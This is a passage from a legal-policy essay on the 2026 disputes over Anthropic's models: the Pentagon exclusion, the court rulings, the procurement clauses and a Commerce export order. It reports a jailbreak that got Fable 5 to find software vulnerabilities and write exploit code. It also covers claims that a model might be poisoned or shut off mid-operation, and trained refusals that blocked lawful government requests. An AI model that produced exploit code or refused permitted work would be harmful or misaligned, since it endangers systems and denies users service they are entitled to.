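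On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. He also extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

### The demand for six more months of service

Hegseth's post said Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services to the Pentagon for no more than six months, to allow a smooth transition. He cited no contract term or statute for this part of the order. Contractors' usual duty to keep performing may not have covered Anthropic, because its Pentagon deal was an other transaction agreement and it provided its classified work through Palantir.

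It is also unclear what Anthropic could have withheld, since the copies of Claude on classified networks would have kept running without the company's help. Like Larkfield's chief executive, Anthropic could have withdrawn its staff and refused to supply newer models. That would have made the six months unpleasant for the Pentagon but would not have cut off its access to Claude.

Anthropic had already offered to help with a handover, so the government did not have to test whether it could compel the company to help. If Anthropic had refused, Hegseth's post alone would have been a weak basis for forcing it. The government would have needed a contract that required continued service, or the statute Hegseth had mentioned on 24 February.

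### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The Pentagon routinely uses section 101 of the Act to put its orders ahead of other customers', mostly for ordinary military supplies. To do this, it gives a contract a priority rating, which makes the contract a **rated order**. DO-rated orders take precedence over commercial orders, and DX-rated orders take precedence over both.

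Commerce Department regulations normally require a supplier to accept a rated order if it can fill it, and forbid it to charge more or impose worse terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. If it later finds that it can't deliver on time, it must tell the customer.

Suppose the defence department sends Larkfield a rated order for a year of Heron on a classified cloud when Larkfield's servers are full. Larkfield must make room by delaying or limiting service to commercial customers, even if it earns more from them. It can't reject the order on the grounds that its chief executive dislikes the department's plans.

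A person who wilfully disobeys can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term would matter to its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, which would be more useful in practice because the government wants a working model more than a conviction.

Section 707 protects a company from liability for damages that result from complying with the Act. Larkfield could use it as a defence if a commercial customer sued over the delay. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied the protection broadly in a dispute between Eastern Air Lines and McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late while giving priority to military production for the Vietnam War. The court threw out a verdict of about $24.5 million against the manufacturer and accepted that the protection could cover compliance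 with informal government requests as well as formal orders.

The protection doesn't make the government pay a supplier's losses. Chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated orders later paid to settle claims by veterans, and in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse them. A developer forced to supply a model for a dangerous use might also have to bear its own losses if victims sued.

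### Whether the Act could remove usage limits

The statute leaves unclear whether the government can use a rated order to change a company's terms of sale. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have replied that the terms weren't fixed, since Anthropic had written a special policy for defence customers and had offered to loosen it again.

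The Pentagon's case would be reasonable if it wanted the same Claude under a different contract, but weaker if it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for a product or service it doesn't supply, and a retrained model is arguably a new product. The government might then turn to the Act's separate, broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities, but Anthropic could object that the Constitution's protection of free speech prevents officials from dictating how it trains a model. A court would have had little precedent to guide it.

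A rated order also wouldn't settle what happens if the developer finds a dangerous fault. Larkfield could say that it hadn't wilfully failed to perform, because no safe version of Heron existed to deliver. The department could say that it had ordered Heron with its faults and would accept the risk. Larkfield's best course would be to report the fault at once and ask the department to change the order. If it switched the model off first, a judge might find that it had wilfully failed to perform.

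The Act's main powers are temporary. A long extension expired on 30 September 2025, and the short one that followed was due to end on 30 September 2026. The Pentagon could therefore have used rated orders during the February dispute, but an order placed in December 2026 would be valid only if Congress had extended the powers again. Section 707 is permanent, so companies that complied with earlier orders keep their protection even if the main powers lapse.

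### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a claim that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic couldn't reach the deal. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed the designation of Anthropic.

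The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", with limits that mostly follow existing law and policy. For example, the models may not direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

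OpenAI says these limits will survive a change in the law because the contract refers to the laws and policies that exist today. The extracts it published support this only in part. They cite one directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the ban depends on whether policy "requires" human control, and nothing in the extracts rules out the effect of later policy changes. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that relaxing the department's policy would also narrow the ban.

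OpenAI relies more on its cloud hosting and safety filters. It doesn't install models on drones or other equipment in the field, where they might have to work without a connection, and it argues that this alone rules out fully autonomous weapons. That claim is too strong, because a weapon with a good connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre, though the contract and the filters would still be obstacles.

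OpenAI says only that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". The published extracts contain no termination clause, so they don't show whether OpenAI would first have to give notice, wait for the Pentagon to correct the breach, or keep serving it during a dispute. Ordinary federal contracts often require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. A right to terminate for the Pentagon's breach also doesn't help OpenAI if the fault lies in its own model.

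Somewhat oddly, the Pentagon punished Anthropic over contractual limits that the company couldn't enforce from outside, then accepted filters that OpenAI runs and can update. A filter could block a lawful request in the middle of an operation, which the official had told Axios would be unworkable. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or cared most about having the words "all lawful purposes" in the contract.

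### Other firms on classified networks

By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to remove the safeguards that apply to ordinary users from their unclassified work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted all three to accept any lawful use on classified networks too. The official who spoke to Axios said one company had accepted by the middle of the month, but did not say which.

The Pentagon soon had several alternatives to Claude. xAI agreed to classified use of Grok shortly before Anthropic's deadline, and in the spring the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with a larger group including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google's agreement reportedly discourages mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but says Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If so, Google accepted in writing the principle over which Anthropic had lost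 the Pentagon's business. The additional suppliers also made a shutdown less of a threat to the Pentagon, because an agency with two approved models can lose one and keep working.

### The procurement clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration tried to write a similar principle into civilian contracts. Its draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system could not have refused requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but the vendor would not have had to retrain the model. A developer that had trained refusals into its model could hardly have removed them without retraining it.

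Contractors objected that the draft was too broad, and GSA published a second version on 17 June. Lawyers disagreed about whether this version kept the rule against refusals. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA removed it, while Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists it among the core obligations. The first account is more convincing because it identifies the licence provision that GSA deleted.

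GSA issued the clause on 28 September and put it into effect on 19 October through a class deviation, which lets an agency change its contract terms before it completes a formal rule. The clause remains GSA policy in December 2026, and the formal rulemaking is still to come. It applies to new GSA purchases of large language models that handle government data, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. It doesn't govern the Pentagon's own agreements with developers.

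The issued clause gives the government more freedom to suspend use of a model than the drafts did. Under the March and June versions, an agency could suspend use until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. The issued text lets the government suspend use "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The vendor must also provide commercially reasonable means for human oversight and intervention, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

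The new clause gives the vendor no matching right. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause supplements GSA's standard terms, which already forbid suppliers from suspending service unilaterally, and overrides the vendor's commercial agreements.

The clause also regulates changes to a model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists the main deadlines, and FedScoop adds the deadline for changes that weaken safeguards.

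| Event | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| It plans to add or replace a model | Give 30 days' written notice |
| Another company retires the model it relies on | Tell the agency within five business days of that company's notice, and make best efforts to provide the successor |
| A change materially weakens safeguards or accuracy, or increases bias | Tell the agency within seven days |

Suppose a reseller supplies Heron to the benefits agency, and Larkfield announces that it will retire the model in six months. The reseller must pass on the news within a week and then try to get the agency access to Heron 2. If Larkfield instead sells to the agency directly and wants to replace Heron for commercial reasons, it must give 30 days' notice.

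Larkfield can't wait 30 days to act on a dangerous fault, and the clause has separate rules for emergency changes. These rules should make it easier for Larkfield to switch the agency to Heron 2 the same afternoon, but they don't clearly allow it to leave the agency with no model. If Heron 2 has the same fault, Larkfield's lawyers should ask the contracting officer to use the government's right to suspend. The agency can then stop using Heron immediately without Larkfield having to break its contract.

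## The lawsuits of 2026: what two courts found about the vendor's control

The Pentagon justified its exclusion of Anthropic partly by claiming that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts, and the government dropped that claim within weeks. A federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under a broader statute, for reasons that did not depend on whether Anthropic could switch Claude off.

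### Could Anthropic disable Claude during an operation?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He also warned that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 17 March, after Anthropic had sued, he told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

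Anthropic replied with sworn statements about Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users, from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called this evidence unrebutted. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 through other companies' platforms.

A Claude Gov model doesn't change after it is deployed. Once Anthropic delivers it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, the company can't access that copy, read the prompts analysts type into it, shut it down, or send it small corrections. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon then decides whether to replace the old one with it.

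The Pentagon and outside cloud firms test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate the work it will do and compare its answers with a baseline and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block an answer. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use, so an agency using that version would have had more reason to worry about the vendor's control.

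The government soon changed its argument. In his next statement, dated 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off and discussed only the danger of new versions. Government lawyers later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Judge Rita Lin answered that the Pentagon controlled when it installed future models and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. The Pentagon had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

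The evidence on remote access came from Anthropic's own staff, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and could have contradicted it if it were wrong. The evidence on testing is less reassuring, because a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of missing a fault that appears once in every 100,000. That is a good reason to be cautious about any developer's model, so it does not justify excluding only Anthropic's.

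### What the usage policy could and couldn't do

The California court described Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit", because the company had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had broken the policy's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a contractor or a newspaper.

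Anthropic had a different kind of influence through training. During training, Claude learns to refuse some requests, and it still refuses them on a closed network. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

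Anthropic couldn't switch off a copy of its model that the Pentagon already had, but before delivery it had influenced what that copy would refuse to do. Lin gave more weight to the company's inability to switch the copy off, and the appeals court gave more weight to its influence over the refusals.

### The two supply chain statutes

In early March Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes. One was section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, which Congress passed after the Pentagon became worried about attacks through foreign-made components. The other was section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), while challenges under section 3252 start in a federal trial court. Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March.

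The two definitions of a supply chain risk have the same structure but differ in a few important words.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
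| What they might do it to | The design, production, distribution, operation or maintenance of a national security system | The same stages, plus disposition and retirement, of information technology generally |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function or use | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function or use |

The terms "any person" and "manipulate" need not suggest an enemy, as "adversary" and "subvert" do. The head of any federal agency can also use Section 4713, which defines information technology to include cloud services. Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

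### Judge Lin rules for Anthropic

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. It blocked the President's instruction to all agencies, Hegseth's public order and the section 3252 designation. It didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims by summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. She read section 3252 as aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Even giving the Pentagon the greatest deference, she found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its own product.

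The Pentagon had also skipped steps that its own rules required. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. The rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon used the memorandum by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

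Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post, and Michael had counted its hostile statements to the press as part of the risk in his memorandum. Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing the penalties.

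Lin doubted that officials really regarded Anthropic as a saboteur. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel the company's services as essential to national security. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

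The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. But Anthropic did not show that the President lacked the power to tell every agency to stop using a product. Lin blocked agencies from carrying out his instruction because it was retaliatory and came without a hearing. A president who ordered agencies to stop using a model because of a documented fault would be in a much stronger position, especially if the developer had a chance to respond.

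Lin ruled for five agencies on the claim that they had imposed penalties without legal authority, because the record didn't show that they had made final decisions. One of the five, Veterans Affairs, had only suspended Claude. All five still lost on the constitutional claims.

### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. The order let the Pentagon keep removing Claude despite Lin's injunction, but it didn't decide whether the exclusion was lawful.

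The three judges disagreed at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and that Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

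On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which "manipulates" Claude's design and operation in the ordinary sense of the word. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he therefore called the manipulation a "certainty" and not merely a risk. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

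Katsas also explained why the Pentagon could reasonably regard this as dangerous. Claude's trained restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Here Katsas was probably referring to the health agency's trouble in 2025. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed using Claude in an overseas operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

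This argument is better than the one in Michael's memorandum because it doesn't require Anthropic to have any access to the Pentagon's network. A commander could lose Claude at a bad moment because of a refusal that Anthropic trained into it a year earlier. Testing should catch common refusals but may miss rare ones.

But the argument applies to every frontier developer. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI also runs safety filters on its classified service for the Pentagon. If these practices count as manipulation, the definition covers almost every developer, and a developer's main protection is the separate requirement that the exclusion be necessary.

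The majority didn't apply that requirement strictly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the judges accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow and costly review of each system that used Claude. Anthropic objected that the designation labeled it a threat to national security. The majority replied that ending the company's contracts for the same stated reasons would have been just as damaging, and noted that its reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

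### Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" out of context. In section 4713, "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Under that approach, the phrase covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation, and a company that openly tells its customer what its product won't do is not deceiving the customer.

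She also objected to the consequences. As MeriTalk quotes her, a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She didn't think Congress had intended this when it passed a law against threats such as foreign sabotage. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, but her own words point the other way.)

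The majority can reply that Congress could have reused "adversary" and "subvert" from section 3252 but chose broader words in 2018. This point is good but not decisive, because Congress might have written "any person" to cover criminals and disgruntled employees, who can be hostile without being foreign adversaries. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind.

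The two courts' readings of the statutes don't directly conflict. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, and held only that section 4713 does not.

### Why the courts disagreed about retaliation

Their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements. It noted that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through years of its advocacy and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the continued negotiations. She reasoned that if officials were still willing to sign a deal in March, the contract dispute couldn't explain why they had publicly punished the company.

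The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin considered the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, both of which are hard to explain as ordinary contract management. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain, which a customer might have made for business reasons.

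The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to object before acting. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to act fast and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Lin saw no emergency, and relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August, which held that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, should have had a chance to respond before the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company. The difference between the cases seems to be that the D.C. Circuit majority believed the Pentagon's claim of urgency about Claude. That is a generous view, since the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

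### The case for the government

The Pentagon's supporters think the dispute is about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. He agrees with Lin that invoking national security can't end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

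Michael made a similar point after the September ruling, writing that soldiers would sleep better knowing "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". The Fox News report *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, calling the April order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

Thayer's concern is legitimate, because a commander planning an operation needs to know what the software will do. But the Pentagon could have addressed it by testing Claude for the uses it cared about, or by buying from someone else, a right Lin never questioned.

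The government's best answer is that if it had only stopped buying from Anthropic directly, Claude would have remained in products that other contractors supply. A designation also covers those subcontracts. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors. But those rules mostly depend on suspending or debarring the company first, which takes time and gives it procedural rights. A department that seriously distrusted a supplier during a war would have some reason to want a faster method.

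### Could the power to suspend service be a supply chain risk?

National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could cover ordinary commercial features. A software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and a developer that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product. If this is correct, the ability to shut down a hosted model might be enough to get a developer excluded.

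The statutory definition gives this warning considerable support. Suppose a defence department uses Heron on Larkfield's servers, and Larkfield suspends Heron after finding a dangerous fault. Larkfield has changed the operation of an information technology product in a way that denies its use. On the majority's reading, Larkfield's good motive makes no difference. The statute also covers manipulating a product's retirement, which might include withdrawing a model early.

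The judges ruled only on open training, but their readings suggest how each would treat other conduct.

| What the developer does | Section 3252, as Lin reads it | Section 4713, as Henderson reads it | Section 4713, as the majority reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly plants a fault to disrupt military systems | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Openly trains the model to refuse some tasks | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
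| Openly suspends a hosted model over a safety fault | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Declines to sell the next version | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful |

Meeting the definition isn't enough for an exclusion, though. The Pentagon could cite a history of refusals and a contract dispute against Anthropic. A bare ability to cut off service, which every cloud firm has, would be much weaker evidence. An official must also consider less intrusive measures. The government can avoid a cut-off for non-payment by paying its bills, and surprise updates by testing each one before it takes effect, as it did with Claude. A court that took the requirement seriously should reject an exclusion based on either example.

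National Law Review is therefore right about how far the definition reaches, but probably too pessimistic about ordinary software firms. A frontier developer faces more risk because it may have announced that it would withdraw a dangerous model. If Larkfield's contract lets it suspend Heron over a serious fault, that term protects it against a claim for breach, but an official could also cite the term as evidence of a supply chain risk.

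Larkfield should probably still ask for the term. A department that agreed would find it harder to argue later that only exclusion could protect national security. Larkfield could also promise to keep Heron 2 ready and to give the department an hour to switch over, unless the fault was too dangerous to allow the delay. These promises would make a suspension less disruptive, and they are the kind of less intrusive measure that the statute requires officials to consider.

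The threat of exclusion could affect a decision to shut down a model far more than the threat of contract damages. Anthropic estimated, for its lawsuit, that the full set of measures against it would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The estimate included the effect of the business ban, which the government later stopped defending. But even a small fraction of the estimated loss would far exceed the cost of replacing a chatbot at one agency.

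An exclusion also wouldn't get Heron running again, because it only lets the government remove a supplier.

### What neither court decided

Neither court decided whether a developer may shut down a hosted model that the government is using. Both cases concerned a model that Anthropic could not reach after delivery and had not suspended. The judges therefore had no reason to decide whether a safety shutdown would breach a contract, whether the government could get a court order to restore service, or how dangerous a fault would have to be to justify a shutdown.

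A developer that hosts its own model also couldn't rely on the evidence that helped Anthropic in California, Ramasamy's sworn statement that the company had no means of shutting Claude off. An executive at a developer with working access to a classified cloud could not say that under oath. Michael's original fear of a shutdown in the middle of an operation would be technically plausible in that case. The Pentagon would still need evidence that the developer was likely to shut the model off, and under section 3252 it would have to show a risk of hostile sabotage or subversion.

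The courts also didn't settle whether Hegseth could have forced Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for six months. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that this demand contradicted the claim that Claude was too dangerous for contractors to use. The government could answer that removing Claude abruptly would also be dangerous, as is often true of software that people rely on.

### Where the cases stand

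On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which requires a majority vote of the court's active judges. A Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but the other judges could adopt the argument in Henderson's dissent.

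In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal matters less now because Lin granted permanent relief in August. To overturn that ruling, the government would have to appeal from the final judgment, normally within 60 days. It isn't clear whether the government has done so.

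The Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 has stayed in force because no court has suspended it, and a request for rehearing doesn't suspend it.

| Measure against Anthropic | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|
| President's instruction to all agencies | Agencies may not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Set aside |
| Section 3252 designation | Set aside |
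| Section 4713 exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work | In force |

A civilian agency can therefore use Claude, while the Pentagon can keep it off its own systems and out of its contractors' Pentagon work. Commercial customers can keep using Claude, including military contractors in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

Contractors may still find it hard to tell which uses are banned. National Law Review explains that the ban reaches them through a clause in individual contracts, FAR 52.204-30, and through agency instructions and requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. The clause forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". An engineer who uses Claude to design a radar part for the Pentagon clearly breaks that rule. It is less clear whether the same company's accounts department may use a bookkeeping program with Claude built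 in, and some contractors may remove Claude everywhere rather than work out which uses are allowed.

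## June 2026: the Commerce Department order that took two models offline

The Pentagon's exclusion removed Claude from military work but left everyone else free to use it. On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting that exclusion in court, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to two new models. The order cut off every customer worldwide by about 10 p.m. that night, without the government touching any servers, and the public did not regain access until 1 July.

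### The voluntary testing order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release. As Tillipman describes it, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using a classified test of the model's capabilities. The developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

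An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony for it after technology leaders objected, partly because they feared that voluntary review would become a licensing system. The version Trump signed cut the period to 30 days and stated that nothing in the testing section authorises mandatory licensing.

This gave Anthropic limited protection. Officials had until 1 August to write the testing procedure, so there was none to follow in June. The executive order also created no rights that a company could enforce in court. And the promise not to use one section of it for licensing didn't take away powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in other laws.

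### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests to it that looked like hacking, including many that were harmless.

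The American and British governments examined Fable before its launch, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch date several times and heard no objection (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, took the findings to the administration. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that night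 or the next morning.

### The calls and the letter

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, all took part, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Dario Amodei told them that the problem was limited and specific, and nobody had found a way to remove all of Fable's restrictions.

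At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. The deadline passed with the models still running. Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, then called Amodei to warn him that a letter was coming.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It said Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located (News Times, 2026). Lutnick also warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios.

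Based on what is publicly known, Anthropic could lawfully refuse the 1 p.m. demand because the officials cited no statute that required it to obey. Ignoring the letter would have been risky, and Anthropic cut off the last users less than five hours after receiving it.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter left Americans free to use both models. Anthropic withdrew them from Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time.

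The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because export rules don't treat lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Anthropic would have had to distinguish a French engineer with a green card from her French colleague on a temporary visa.

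It was even harder to identify people who used a model through a business customer. Suppose an insurer has built Larkfield's model Heron into claims software used by four hundred employees, a dozen of them foreign nationals without green cards. Larkfield sees only one account and one access key. The insurer may know who typed each question, but perhaps not if its software forwards questions automatically. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses about this kind of indirect use, including by software agents.

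The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so some of the engineers best placed to repair the safeguards may have lost lawful access to the models they needed to test.

Lutnick's reported reply to Amodei suggests that he expected this. Export law regulates transfers to foreigners, and it probably does not let the Commerce Department forbid an American company to serve Americans. The department wrote an order that Anthropic could obey only by shutting the models down, and so got a result it might not have been able to order directly. The government could answer that it had no duty to tailor a security order to a company that never checked who its users were.

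Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If it collects that data, it might be able to obey a similar order without cutting off American agencies.

### Who decided to comply

Amodei dealt with Lutnick himself, and Anthropic announced that it was complying with the order but disagreed with it. None of the detailed news accounts mentions a board vote or any role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Tom Brown, a co-founder, and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, became more involved as the talks turned technical, but one source told Axios that nobody replaced Amodei. Amodei and his executives most likely made the decision to comply, perhaps after telling the directors.

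A board meeting would probably have changed little, because directors can't knowingly defy a binding order and would have had only an evening to discuss it. They had a more useful choice earlier that day, before the government's request became an order, and over the following two weeks, when Anthropic could have sued but chose to negotiate.

### What happened to government users

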